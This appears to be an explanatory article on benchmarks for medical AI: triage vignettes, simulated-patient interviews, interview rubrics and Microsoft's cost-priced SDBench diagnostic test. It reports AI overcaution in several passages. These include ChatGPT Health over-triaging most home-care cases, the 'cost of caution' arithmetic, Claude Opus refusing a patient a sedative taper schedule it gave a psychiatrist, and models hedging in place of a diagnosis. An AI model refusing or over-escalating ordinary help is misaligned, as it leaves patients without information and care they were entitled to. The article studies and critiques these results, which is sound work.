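Triage means deciding how soon a patient needs care. Under-triage means assigning too little urgency, and over-triage means assigning too much. The best-known recent test is reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026). The researchers wrote 60 vignettes and presented each to OpenAI's consumer health tool in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and sex. The tool had to choose one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

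One patient was a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The correct answer was the emergency department, but ChatGPT Health nearly always chose care within 24 to 48 hours. It made what many doctors would consider a less serious mistake with a young adult who had bright red rectal bleeding, probably from hemorrhoids. The correct answer was to monitor the bleeding at home, but the tool recommended seeing a doctor in 31 of 32 answers.

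ChatGPT Health made headlines for under-triaging 52% of emergencies. That figure represents 33 of 64 answers, all about two conditions, and 28 of the 33 concerned the asthma case. In 128 answers about four classic emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis, it missed none. It over-triaged 65% of the cases in which the patient could have stayed at home. Across all cases with a single correct triage level, over-triage was more common (24.8%) than under-triage (9.0%).

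Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same emergency vignettes to six other models. With the original instructions, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. When the researchers reworded the cases as patients' messages and let the models answer in prose, they under-triaged 50% of the time. When the researchers asked for a single-letter answer to the same messages, the rate was 21%.

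The 50% figure makes the prose answers look more alarming than they were. They typically told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The scale has no level for "today," so the graders recorded this as 24 to 48 hours. The best single reply to the daughter, that her mother should see a doctor today or go to the emergency department now if her vision has changed, would be recorded the same way. A physician on the team judged the two sampled answers of this kind safe and appropriate.

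A benchmark can also record how far off an answer was. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) numbers its four triage levels from 1 to 4 and calculates the error as the chatbot's level minus the correct one. If these errors were averaged, a patient sent home too soon could cancel out another sent to hospital needlessly, so the study also uses their absolute size. *ELICITED* (2026) counts by how many levels a model underestimated urgency. The ranking of models changes with the size of error counted, because the model that under-triages most often doesn't always make the largest errors.

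A chatbot's stated confidence does not reliably show when it is wrong. The chatbots in the psychiatric study missed 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time. In *ELICITED*, however, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they badly under-triaged a patient.

### The cost of caution

A model can avoid under-triage altogether by sending everyone to the emergency department. Take 1,000 people with headaches, 10 of whom have an emergency. The model that sends everyone misses nobody but makes 990 needless referrals. Suppose a second model misses one of the 10 emergencies and needlessly refers 50 of the others. If a missed emergency is w times as bad as a needless referral, the total costs are:

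- Sends everyone: 990
- Uses judgment: w + 50

The first model, which refers everyone, is better only if one missed emergency is worse than 940 needless referrals (w > 940). Suppose instead that a benchmark has 500 emergencies and 500 harmless cases, and that the second model makes both errors at about the same rates as before, missing 50 emergencies and needlessly referring 25 people. The weighted error totals are then 500 for the first model and 50w + 25 for the second, so referring everyone is better once w exceeds 9.5. A benchmark with this many emergencies can reward a degree of caution that would overwhelm a real hospital. Benchmarks should include enough harmless cases, and their results should be published with both error rates and the weight given to each error.

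A model can under-triage fewer cases than another without over-triaging more. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of cases and over-triaged 5.3%, while Grok 4.1 under-triaged 13.3% and over-triaged 7.3%.

A model can also be too cautious and withhold information. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scores harmful statements and harmful omissions separately over 60 scenarios. Six are controls in which caution is correct, so a model that answers everything can't do well on all of them. In one scenario, a patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left, cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks, and asks how to reduce the dose. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule in all five graded answers but gave one to a psychiatrist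 who asked about the same situation.

It is debatable whether the refusals were wrong. They included warnings against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription, and even according to the benchmark's own reference answer, ten days is too short for a safe reduction. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of grader. In 87% of the answers where a detailed evaluation by Claude Opus 4.6 found a harmful omission, the main grader, Gemini 3 Flash, found none. Two physicians who used the same rubric as Gemini agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Gringras blames the rubric, which limits the penalty for a refusal that refers the patient to usable help.

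*NOHARM* combines both kinds of error in a severity-weighted F1 score, calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of a reply's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the reply included. Mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24.

In an invented version of the headache case, the appropriate actions are giving glucocorticoids today (severe harm if omitted, weight 24) and taking a biopsy (moderate harm if omitted, weight 8). Needless measures, such as a hospital admission, could each do moderate harm (weight 8).

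| Reply | Precision | Recall | Weighted F1 | F1 without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy only | 8/8 = 1.00 | 8/32 = 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Both actions and one needless measure | 32/40 = 0.80 | 32/32 = 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Both actions and three needless measures | 32/56 = 0.57 | 32/32 = 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

The reply that omits the treatment ranks above the one that recommends too much of everything when harms are unweighted, but it ranks last when they are weighted. Wu and colleagues chose weights of 1, 8 and 24 because these gave stable rankings, not because they judged one severe harm to be as bad as 24 mild ones. Their raters considered only medical harm to the patient, so a model loses points for recommending an unnecessary night in the emergency department if something there could hurt her, but not for the wait or the bill.

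## Simulated patients who must be questioned

HealthBench ends the conversation before the daughter can answer a question from the model. Testing how a model uses an answer requires a simulated patient, and most benchmarks of this kind use a second language model for that role.

The test starts from a case file that lists the patient's symptoms, history and diagnosis. The simulated patient works from this file, usually with the diagnosis removed, and opens with a complaint of a sentence or two. The model under test questions the patient one turn at a time until it commits to a diagnosis or a plan, or runs out of turns. A grader, often a third model, then compares the model's diagnosis with the one in the file and may also score its questions.

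This is close to an OSCE station with programs in place of the actor and the examiner, and it takes far less time. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, estimate that people would need about 500 hours to act out 10,000 such conversations, and experts would need another 650 hours to assess them. Their program completes the same number in two or three days, plus about 15 hours of checking by experts.

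Suppose the file describes the 71-year-old woman with the headache. She begins by saying that one side of her head has hurt for three weeks and that her jaw hurts when she eats. One model asks when the jaw pain started, and she says it was soon after she got new dentures. In answer to its other questions, she says that painkillers barely help, that she has not had such headaches before and that she sleeps well. The model diagnoses a strained jaw joint and sends her back to the dentist.

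Another model asks the same questions but also asks whether her eyesight has changed. "My right eye went dark this morning, for five minutes or so," she says. "It's fine now." That answer makes giant cell arteritis much more likely, so the model sends her to hospital. Both models may know the disease equally well, and both would pick B on the exam.

### From exam question to conversation

Johri and colleagues built CRAFT-MD to measure how much accuracy a model loses when it has to gather the facts itself. Of the 2,000 cases, 1,800 came from MedQA and 200 were about skin diseases. The team wrote half of the skin cases specifically for the test, so that no model could have seen them in training. Each model diagnosed the cases from the full vignette and from a conversation, both with and without four answer options.

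Two further versions of the test help to explain the losses. In one, the model receives only the patient's opening statement and must answer immediately. In the other, a program rewrites the finished conversation as a single paragraph, so the model receives the facts it gathered in the familiar format of a vignette. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses for GPT-4 and OpenAI's later o1-preview. The GPT-4 figures come from the original paper, and the o1-preview figures come from the project's leaderboard, Rajpurkar Lab's *CRAFT-MD*.

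| What the model received | GPT-4, with options | GPT-4, without | o1-preview, with options | o1-preview, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vignette | 82.0 | 48.6 | 93.1 | 51.0 |
| Conversation | 62.7 | 26.4 | 74.5 | 36.5 |
| Conversation rewritten as a paragraph | 66.9 | 27.2 | 76.8 | 32.1 |
| Opening statement only | 52.0 | 13.3 | 62.4 | 21.2 |

GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82.0% in the ordinary exam format to 26.4% in a conversation without answer options. Most of the drop, 33 points, came from removing the options, and another 22 points came from the conversation. The options also make interviewing look easier than it is, because GPT-4 picked the right diagnosis from four choices 52% of the time before asking any questions.

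The rewritten conversations show why GPT-4 lost the other 22 points. Turning each conversation into a tidy paragraph added only 4 points with options and less than 1 point without them. It should have helped much more if GPT-4 had uncovered the facts but lost track of them over many turns. The paragraph still lacked whatever the patient had never revealed, and this seems to have lowered GPT-4's score much more than the untidiness of a conversation did. Dermatologists who read a sample of the conversations judged that GPT-4 had taken a complete history in 71% of them and had learned enough to single out one most likely diagnosis in only 53%.

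Some of the accuracy that models lose without answer options is due to ambiguous questions. An exam vignette only needs enough detail to separate the right answer from the three wrong ones, so several diagnoses may fit once the options are removed. Models did better on the skin cases that experts considered to have a single answer. But dermatologists scored 86% on the skin vignettes with options and 87% without, so specialists could answer most of them without the list.

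### Findings a patient cannot report

In CRAFT-MD, the model under test had instructions to ask about symptoms, medical history, medications and family history, but it could question only the patient. Much of the useful information in a vignette comes from an examination or a laboratory. For example, a woman with a headache can describe her jaw pain, but she doesn't know her erythrocyte sedimentation rate.

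Sangwon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, repeated the conversion with 608 questions that neurosurgeons use for self-assessment. They first followed CRAFT-MD and then added a separate data agent, which holds the examination findings, laboratory results and scans and releases them on request. These are GPT-4o's scores on the 218 questions that didn't depend on an image:

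| What GPT-4o received | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Full vignette | 89.0% | 78.4% |
| Conversation with the patient only | 60.9% | 30.3% |
| Conversation with the patient and the data agent | 67.4% | 61.8% |

Without answer options, the data agent restored about two-thirds of what GPT-4o had lost when vignettes were replaced with conversations. In a test with only a patient, all of that loss would have looked like poor interviewing. GPT-4o's interviewing was partly at fault, since 73% of the questions contained examination or test findings and it asked the patient for them in only about 30% of cases. But it had been instructed to interview a patient, and few patients know their scan results in detail. The same problem presumably lowered the conversation scores in CRAFT-MD.

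Ten neurosurgery residents (doctors training in the specialty) also used the version with the data agent. Without answer options, they got 70.0% right, against 28.3% for GPT-4o, and needed fewer turns. With options, they did no better than the model. But the comparison used only eight questions, and the gap was widest where the diagnosis depended on reading an image (60% against 10%), so it may be due more to how well GPT-4o reads images than to how well it asks questions.

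AgentClinic, an early multi-agent benchmark with a simulated patient, already let models seek information from more than one place in 2024. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a setting in which diagnosis is a sequence of decisions and the model can use images, outside tools and health records. AgentClinic also found interactive diagnosis much harder than answering fixed questions. In later designs, the data agent acts as a gatekeeper that releases one finding at a time, sometimes at a price.

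### Why doctors won one contest and lost another

Two studies from 2026 put doctors and models in front of the same simulated patients and got opposite results.

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) converted 1,387 cases into patient records with 24 fields, such as the location of the pain, past diagnoses and tobacco use. Nearly half of the cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the rest from MedQA and MedMCQA. Removing the answer options lowered models' scores by 10 to 26 points. Replacing the full record with a simulated patient they had to question lowered scores by a further 13 to 39 points. The best of the 15 models, Kimi-K2.5, fell from 72.0% with the full records to 41.9% in conversation.

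On 60 hard cases, three resident physicians averaged 48% and five of the models averaged 27%. The residents took about 7 turns per case and the models about 12. Mohamed and colleagues reviewed 943 failed conversations from three models. In 30%, the model had never asked the few questions that reviewers considered decisive. In 40%, it had gathered enough evidence but hedged or gave general advice about further tests. Some of that hedging might be reasonable with a real patient, but only a diagnosis counts as a correct answer on this test.

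*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested Doctorina, a commercial patient-facing system that combines several OpenAI models. Doctorina interviewed simulated patients in Polish and named the designated diagnosis in 82.0% of 150 cases, while eight physicians averaged 57.0%. Reviewers scored Doctorina's plans for diagnostic tests at 89.4 out of 100 and the physicians' at 66.9. For initial treatment, the scores were 83.7 and 61.2.

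| | Mohamed and colleagues | Nkansah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 60 hard ones, from exams and a journal | 150 newly written ones, mostly common conditions |
| Doctors | 3 residents: 48% | 5 specialists and 3 residents: 57% |
| AI systems | 5 older models: 23% to 32% | Doctorina: 82%; 4 newer models: 67% to 79% |
| Model that played the patient | DeepSeek-Chat | OpenAI's o3 |
| Who ran the study | Mainly university researchers | Mainly the company behind Doctorina |

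The choice of cases explains part of the difference. Nkansah and colleagues chose conditions by how often Poland's public health insurer records them, and 97 of the 150 cases had the lowest of three complexity ratings. But easy cases would raise everyone's score, so they don't explain why the doctors scored lower than Doctorina. The doctors' accuracy fell from 64% on the simplest cases to 37% on the most complex, while Doctorina's stayed at about 80%. Only 15 cases were in the most complex group, but nothing suggests that the doctors would have caught up on harder cases.

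The age of the models probably matters more. The five that lost to the residents included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kimi-K2.5, which was right nearly twice as often as GPT-4o on the benchmark's hard cases, was not compared with the residents. In the Polish study, four general models from 2026 also beat the physicians, given only the instruction "Pretend you're a doctor and consult a patient." Kimi K3 came within 4 points of Doctorina on diagnosis, and Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Doctorina for its plans. So the result doesn't depend on anything special about Doctorina.

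The conditions were hard on the physicians. Each had 30 cases to finish in one session of about six hours, or 12 minutes per case without a break. They typed every question, could look nothing up, and had to write out a diagnosis, alternatives, tests and treatment for each case. If a message contained several unrelated questions, the patient answered only one or two. This format puts doctors who usually see and examine people at a large disadvantage that a chatbot doesn't have. But the residents in the other study also had to type, and they worked through 60 cases each, so the format alone cannot explain the reversal.

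The scoring also counted only the case writers' first-choice diagnosis as correct, although they had listed other acceptable diagnoses for each case. If those count too, Doctorina scores 97.3% and the physicians 85.0%, which narrows the gap from 25 points to 12. About half of Doctorina's lead therefore came from matching the writers' first choice among several acceptable diagnoses.

Six of the nine authors list the company A.I. Doctor Medical Assist as their affiliation. The reviewers could see whether an answer came from Doctorina or from a physician, which could have biased them in either direction. Doctorina went through the cases four times, and its development lead determined that two of these runs used the right version of the software. The team based its main result on the one with fewer technical failures. This choice mattered little for the comparison with physicians, because Doctorina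 also outscored them in the other run, by 23.7 points. The outside models took the test more than two months later, and a separate group of reviewers judged them, so small differences in score between Doctorina and those models are weak evidence that one is better.

The cases in *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), the company's earlier benchmark of its own system, also appear to be easy. The system diagnosed 91.3% of 254 cases correctly, but GPT-5 with only a basic prompt reached 86.6%.

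University researchers have interests too, because a benchmark attracts more attention if models fail it. Even so, both results may be right. Older models questioned patients badly enough to do worse than residents on hard cases, and current ones can do better than physicians in typed consultations about mostly common complaints. The second finding still needs to be repeated with reviewers who don't know whose answers they are reading.

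### Scoring the interview

A correct diagnosis can come from a lucky guess after a poor interview, and it does not guarantee good care. In 23 cases in the Polish study, Doctorina named the right disease but had at least one part of its plan rated below "good." In 14 others, it named the wrong disease but proposed tests and treatment that reviewers rated good or excellent. Across all cases, the correlation between a correct diagnosis and the treatment score was only 0.14.

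Some benchmarks therefore score the questions a model asks. Gong and colleagues wrote rubric criteria for what a doctor must ask in each of 5,200 invented cases. For the woman with the headache, one criterion would be that the model asks about her eyesight. Language models drafted the criteria from clinical guidelines, and each was kept only if at least two of three experts voted for it. Each criterion is weighted by importance, and a model's score for a case is the share of the total weight it earns, much as on HealthBench.

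Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the four models, at about 52%. It asked its most useful questions early, and its score leveled off after nine or ten turns. GPT-5 started more slowly but kept improving, while Qwen3-235B scored barely above a third however many turns it had. Three grader models voted on whether a model had met each criterion, and their majority verdict had an F1 of 75% to 79% against experts' verdicts.

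Each case has about 12 criteria, and the instructions capped the interview at 12 turns, so a model that asks one thing at a time would have to meet a criterion with almost every question to cover them all. We don't know how many criteria an experienced doctor would cover under the same limit, so we can't conclude that Gemini conducts half of a proper interview.

*MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) scores much more than the questions a model asks. Nine models held 7,097 conversations with 366 simulated patients, who came for reasons such as asthma, depression or a routine check-up and wanted a diagnosis, a screening test or advice. The rubric has 105 dimensions in 29 categories, modeled on the standards for training American doctors. Some dimensions, such as clarity, apply to every conversation, while others, such as whether the model explores why a patient has stopped taking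 a medicine, apply only to certain visits.

A model grader writes an imagined committee discussion of the conversation, with arguments for and against the doctor's performance. A second grader reads the discussion and scores each dimension from 1 (clearly deficient) to 4 (exemplary). The scale has no middle score, so the grader has to decide whether the performance was acceptable.

GPT-5 was among the strongest models, scoring 60% to 70% for core medical competence and patient safety. Fajardo and colleagues rescale the grades so that 1 becomes 0% and 4 becomes 100%, so these scores look worse than the average grades they represent, which are 2.8 to 3.1 out of 4. All the models were weak at differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings. The graders were models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the models tested.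 But OpenAI's models scored highest in nearly every broad area, so the grading showed no obvious bias toward Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A profile such as "strong on medical knowledge, poor at adapting to the patient" is more useful to a developer than a single percentage because it can show what to fix. But a high process score need not mean more correct diagnoses. In Mohamed and colleagues' study, Kimi-K2.5 uncovered only 14% of the facts in the patient's record but had the highest accuracy. HuatuoGPT, a medical model, uncovered 37% and was less accurate. Longer interviews made the questions more relevant, but accuracy hardly improved after 6 to 12 turns. The residents beat the models with fewer questions, so a checklist that rewards coverage might have ranked them below the models.

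The best argument for scoring the questions a model asks is that some of them matter even when the answer is no. Most people with a headache have normal eyesight, and a model that never asks about it will diagnose most of them correctly. Its diagnostic score will suffer only if the benchmark includes enough patients with arteritis. A criterion that checks whether the model asks about eyesight will show the omission in every headache case.

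### Patients who talk too well

All these scores depend on how the simulated patient behaves. Language models are trained to be helpful and well-spoken, but sick people are often neither. If the woman with the headache opens with "I have jaw claudication and transient monocular vision loss," the model being tested no longer has to ask the questions that would uncover those symptoms.

Plain language is the easiest part of simulating a patient. Johri and colleagues told their patient to use lay terms, and the dermatologists found technical language in only 7% of the conversations they checked, whereas every vignette contained some. But a simulated patient who avoids jargon can still be unusually organized. Chouayfati and colleagues wrote their patients' lines in advance with UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate the messages that people send to ChatGPT, including vague and unfinished ones.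 During the conversation, another model only chooses the line that fits the question. The team also excluded hospital patients who were unlikely to have been able to type to a chatbot, such as those who arrived by ambulance or in extreme pain.

Mohamed and colleagues varied how simulated patients spoke but kept the facts the same. In the educated version of a heart failure case, the patient mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling, and the model then asked about breathlessness when lying down, which led to the diagnosis. In the less educated version, the patient talked about eating too much salt, and the model's diagnosis was a vague stomach complaint. Accuracy differed by 7 to 8 points between the lowest and highest levels of education. That gap would not show up in a test where every patient talks like a doctor. However, a language model simulated how people with little schooling speak,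 so the gap could be quite different for real patients.

Simulated patients may also volunteer too much. Fajardo and colleagues describe this and excessive cooperation as common faults of earlier systems. Their patients have memories drawn from a synthetic medical record and an emotional state of 27 feelings, such as anxiety and relief, which a separate model updates each time the doctor speaks. The emotional state affects which memories the patient recalls and what the patient withholds. This design is more elaborate than an instruction to be reticent, but that alone doesn't make the behavior realistic.

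The simplest way to measure how much a simulated patient reveals is to give the model only the patient's opening statement, as one version of CRAFT-MD does. GPT-4 named the disease 13% of the time without answer options, so the opening statement was usually not enough for a diagnosis. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Kather, 2026) describes a more detailed check of 80 conversations between a simulated patient and MIRA, an AI agent that takes histories and orders tests in a simulated hospital. A physician and a language model each labeled 1,344 of the patient's remarks as relevant or irrelevant to the diagnosis.

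Between 22% and 43% of the remarks were relevant, depending on the disease, and in most conversations the relevant ones were spread throughout. In appendicitis, however, all the relevant facts had emerged by the halfway point. This rules out the most serious concern, that the patient would recite the textbook in the first reply. Without the same count for real patients, we can't tell whether 40% is too high.

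Invented facts are more harmful, because they can mislead a model that has asked the right question. Gong and colleagues measured the hallucination rate in three versions of their simulated patient. With ordinary instructions, it was 0.129. They then broke the case file into single statements, such as "duration: two weeks," and told the patient to answer only from these, which lowered the rate to 0.076. Finally, they added a program that compares each answer with the statements, blocks any answer that conflicts with them, and reminds the patient of the correct fact, which lowered the rate to 0.049.

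Even this may be too high for long interviews. If 0.049 is the chance of an invention in any one answer, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one invention in 12 answers is:

1 − 0.951¹² ≈ 45%

The figure would be 81% without the controls. Many of the invented details will be harmless, but a model that asks more questions encounters more of them, so this fault penalizes thorough questioning.

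Simulated patients can also mislead by following their instructions. The case file for an exam question leaves out most of what a real patient could report. In CRAFT-MD, a patient asked about something outside the file either says that the information is unavailable or denies having the symptom. When Mohamed and colleagues chose a model to play their patients, they counted "no" as the correct answer about any symptom missing from the file. If the file for the headache case doesn't mention the scalp, a good doctor might ask the patient whether it hurts to comb her hair and be told no. "I'm not sure" would be less misleading, because a real patient with arteritis might well have said yes, and the "no" gives the doctor false evidence against the right diagnosis.

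In the first version of the neurosurgery study, 11.1% of the simulated patients conversed normally although their cases suggested that they couldn't, for example because they were barely conscious. Sangwon and colleagues then gave the simulated patients rules for different levels of consciousness and different ages.

Changing only the model that plays the patient can show whether such faults affect the results. Mohamed and colleagues had GPT-4o interview patients played by three different models, on the same 100 cases. GPT-4o diagnosed 29%, 30% and 31% of cases correctly, so the choice of patient model made almost no difference. But all three patients had the same instructions about what to reveal and what to do when the case file lacked an answer, and a fault in those instructions would have affected them equally.

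## Step-by-step diagnosis with priced tests

In the neurosurgery study, GPT-4o could request scans and blood results from the data agent without penalty. Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) puts a price on every test. Nori, Daswani and colleagues built it from 304 case reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025 (*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025). The journal picks these cases because they are difficult and instructive. Many of the diseases are rare, though a few, such as Covid-19 pneumonia, are common.

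The diagnostician, either a doctor or a program, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis, but it can diagnose each case only once.

### The gatekeeper, the judge and the bill

OpenAI's o4-mini, a language model, acts as gatekeeper. It has the full report, including the diagnosis, but gives a test result only if the diagnostician has ordered that test. It refuses vague requests and doesn't interpret results. Unlike a good simulated patient, it also answers in clinical language. SDBench therefore tests whether a diagnostician chooses the right questions, but hardly tests the ability to get answers from a worried person.

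A published report contains only some of the tests that a reasonable doctor might order. In early trials the gatekeeper answered "Not Available" to requests for anything else, and this gave away information. If the woman with the headache were one of the cases, her report would include the artery biopsy but probably not a lumbar puncture, the test for meningitis. A diagnostician who ordered a lumbar puncture and read "Not Available" could guess that she didn't have meningitis. One who ordered the biopsy and got any result would know that her doctors had thought of it too. The reply also put doctors at a disadvantage if they ordered sensible tests that the original team hadn't, because they got no results to work with.

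So the gatekeeper now makes up a result that fits the rest of the case and doesn't mark it as invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of its answers, both real and invented. They flagged eight as possible problems and agreed that none had given away the diagnosis.

A second model, OpenAI's o3, grades the final diagnosis on a scale from 1 to 5. SDBench counts a 4 or 5 as correct. A 4 means that the core disease is right and a missing detail would hardly change the patient's care. The diagnosis must be specific, such as "giant cell arteritis" rather than "some kind of inflammation." Microsoft's own physicians regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with o3's verdict on five, mostly because they found the verdict too strict.

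Each doctor visit costs $300. Any number of consecutive questions counts as one visit, which ends when the diagnostician orders a test. Another program translates each test into a billing code and looks up the code in a large US health system's 2023 price list. It finds a code for more than 98% of tests, and a language model estimates the price of the rest.

### Five doctors played by one model

Nori and colleagues also built a system to take the test, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which a single language model plays a panel of five doctors. "Dr. Hypothesis" lists the three most likely diagnoses and revises their probabilities after each finding. "Dr. Test-Chooser" proposes up to three tests that would best distinguish them. "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, "Dr. Stewardship" argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal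 little, and "Dr. Checklist" checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

A little arithmetic shows what it means for a test to tell two diagnoses apart. Suppose the panel gives the woman with the headache a 30% chance of arteritis and a 70% chance of a strained jaw joint. Suppose also (these figures are invented) that the erythrocyte sedimentation rate is high in 90% of people with arteritis and in 10% of people with a strained jaw. By Bayes' rule, a high result gives:

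P(arteritis | high) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79

A normal result would lower the chance to about 5%. A head MRI would cost many times as much and leave the chance close to 30%, because it looks normal in nearly everyone with either condition. The panel may not do such calculations. In the one full transcript that Nori and colleagues printed, it ranks the diagnoses but gives no probabilities.

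DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese report on Microsoft's later study, describes a case in which the panel helped. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and teeth that loosened and fell out. GPT-5 on its own ordered a series of tests for a nerve disorder and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. With the panel, it linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and found scurvy.

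### One case from start to finish

The patient in the printed transcript is a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. According to the opening summary, scans had also shown thickened soft tissue in her abdomen and chest, including around her heart and blood vessels.

MAI-DxO began with 15 questions in three rounds. The first round covered the patient's symptoms, medicines and past operations. She had been very thirsty for two months, and eight days earlier she had started taking desmopressin, a drug that reduces urine output. The second round, about dry eyes, rashes, travel and family illness, produced little useful information. In the third, MAI-DxO asked why she was taking desmopressin, and the answer was central diabetes insipidus, in which the body lacks the hormone that helps it retain water. It also asked for earlier scans, which showed that the thickened tissue surrounded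 both kidneys and the aorta.

The panel's top candidate was now IgG4-related disease, an inflammatory condition that can thicken tissue in this way. The second was Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in the organs, and the third was lymphoma. The panel ordered a blood test for IgG4 and two sets of routine blood tests, all cheap. The IgG4 level was normal, so Erdheim-Chester disease moved to the top of the list. The panel then ordered a biopsy of the tissue near the kidney, X-rays of the legs, and a test of the biopsy for a mutation called BRAF V600E. All three results fitted Erdheim-Chester disease. MAI-DxO gave the same diagnosis again after a built-in prompt to check whether it was sure, and the diagnosis was correct.

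The 15 questions cost $300 in total because they all came before the first test and so counted as one visit. The six test orders added to that, and the biopsy was presumably the largest expense. The transcript doesn't include a total, but Nori and colleagues give the bills for another case, a patient who drank hand sanitizer while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. Without the panel, o3 suspected that an antibiotic had poisoned the patient. It ordered a brain MRI and a recording of brain activity, ran up a bill of $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO considered poisons available in a hospital from the start and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test confirmed it, and the bill was $795.

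The transcript of the Erdheim-Chester case labels each answer as real or invented, though diagnosticians never see these labels. Of the 21 answers, 12 were invented, including the normal IgG4 level that changed the panel's assessment, the biopsy and the X-rays. The mutation was real. The gatekeeper had the diagnosis when it generated the invented results, and the X-rays showed exactly the pattern that the panel had just described as typical. Real results are often less clear. The physicians who reviewed the gatekeeper's answers checked for hints and leaks, not for whether invented results were as ambiguous as real ones. If the invented results are too clear-cut, SDBench is easier than a real work-up for any model or doctor that orders the right confirming test.

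### Accuracy against cost in 2025

SDBench reports two numbers for each diagnostician, so Nori and colleagues plot them together, with the average bill per case on the horizontal axis and the share of correct diagnoses on the vertical. One diagnostician clearly beats another if it is more accurate and also cheaper. Those that nobody beats in this way form the Pareto frontier, a line along which more accuracy always costs more money. These are some of the points from the June 2025 preprint:

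| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average bill |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

All three versions of MAI-DxO in the table used o3, and they make up the frontier of accuracy against cost. The version with a budget receives the estimated price of each test it orders and can cancel the order. It is more accurate and cheaper than everything in the first three rows. The last version runs several panels separately and has another panel choose the final answer. Its cost includes every test that any of the panels ordered.

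The panel improved the accuracy of most models, by 11 percentage points on average, and helped weak models most. For o3, the accuracy gain from a single panel was not statistically significant, and the main benefit was lower cost.

Microsoft publicized the top score in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), which announced a rate of correct diagnoses "more than four times higher" than that of experienced physicians. The 21 physicians, from the US and the UK, had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, and the best of them got 41% right. They could not use a search engine, a language model or any other online source, because the journal's reports are on the internet and a search might have found the answer. They had no time limit, but Nori and colleagues asked them to finish as many cases as they could,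 and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Their score of 20% is not shocking for a group of mostly family doctors working from memory, for about 12 minutes a case, on some of the most puzzling patients in a leading journal.

### The 2026 study

On October 22, 2026, *Science* published a new version of the study that added a group of physicians who could consult textbooks and the internet. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the journal's cases correctly, compared with 22% for physicians without references and 36% for those with them. The claimed "four times" advantage thus fell to a little over twice, mostly because the physicians could look things up.

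Microsoft also replaced o3 with GPT-5 for the main result. The new score is lower than the 2025 score of 85.5% only because the earlier one combined several panels. A single panel without a budget scored 81.9% with o3 and 83.2% with GPT-5.

The other addition was a set of 325 more typical emergency department cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. Outsiders can now check some of this work. Nori, Daswani and colleagues provide the code and five invented practice cases on the project's website, *SDBench*. Researchers can also apply for access to a set of cases from MIMIC, a database of anonymized hospital records, but they need a license for the journal's reports.

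DoNews gives the bills for the journal's cases:

| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average bill |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with references | 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

Microsoft's researchers told Reuters that work-ups cost less when MAI-DxO designs them than when doctors do (*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, The Express Tribune, 2026). That is true of the version with a budget, but the version behind the headline 83% cost about $700 more per case than the physicians with references. But SDBench counts costs only up to the diagnosis, even if it is wrong, while a real patient with a wrong diagnosis goes on to have more tests. Per correct diagnosis, the physicians spent about $13,100 and the 83% version about $6,500.

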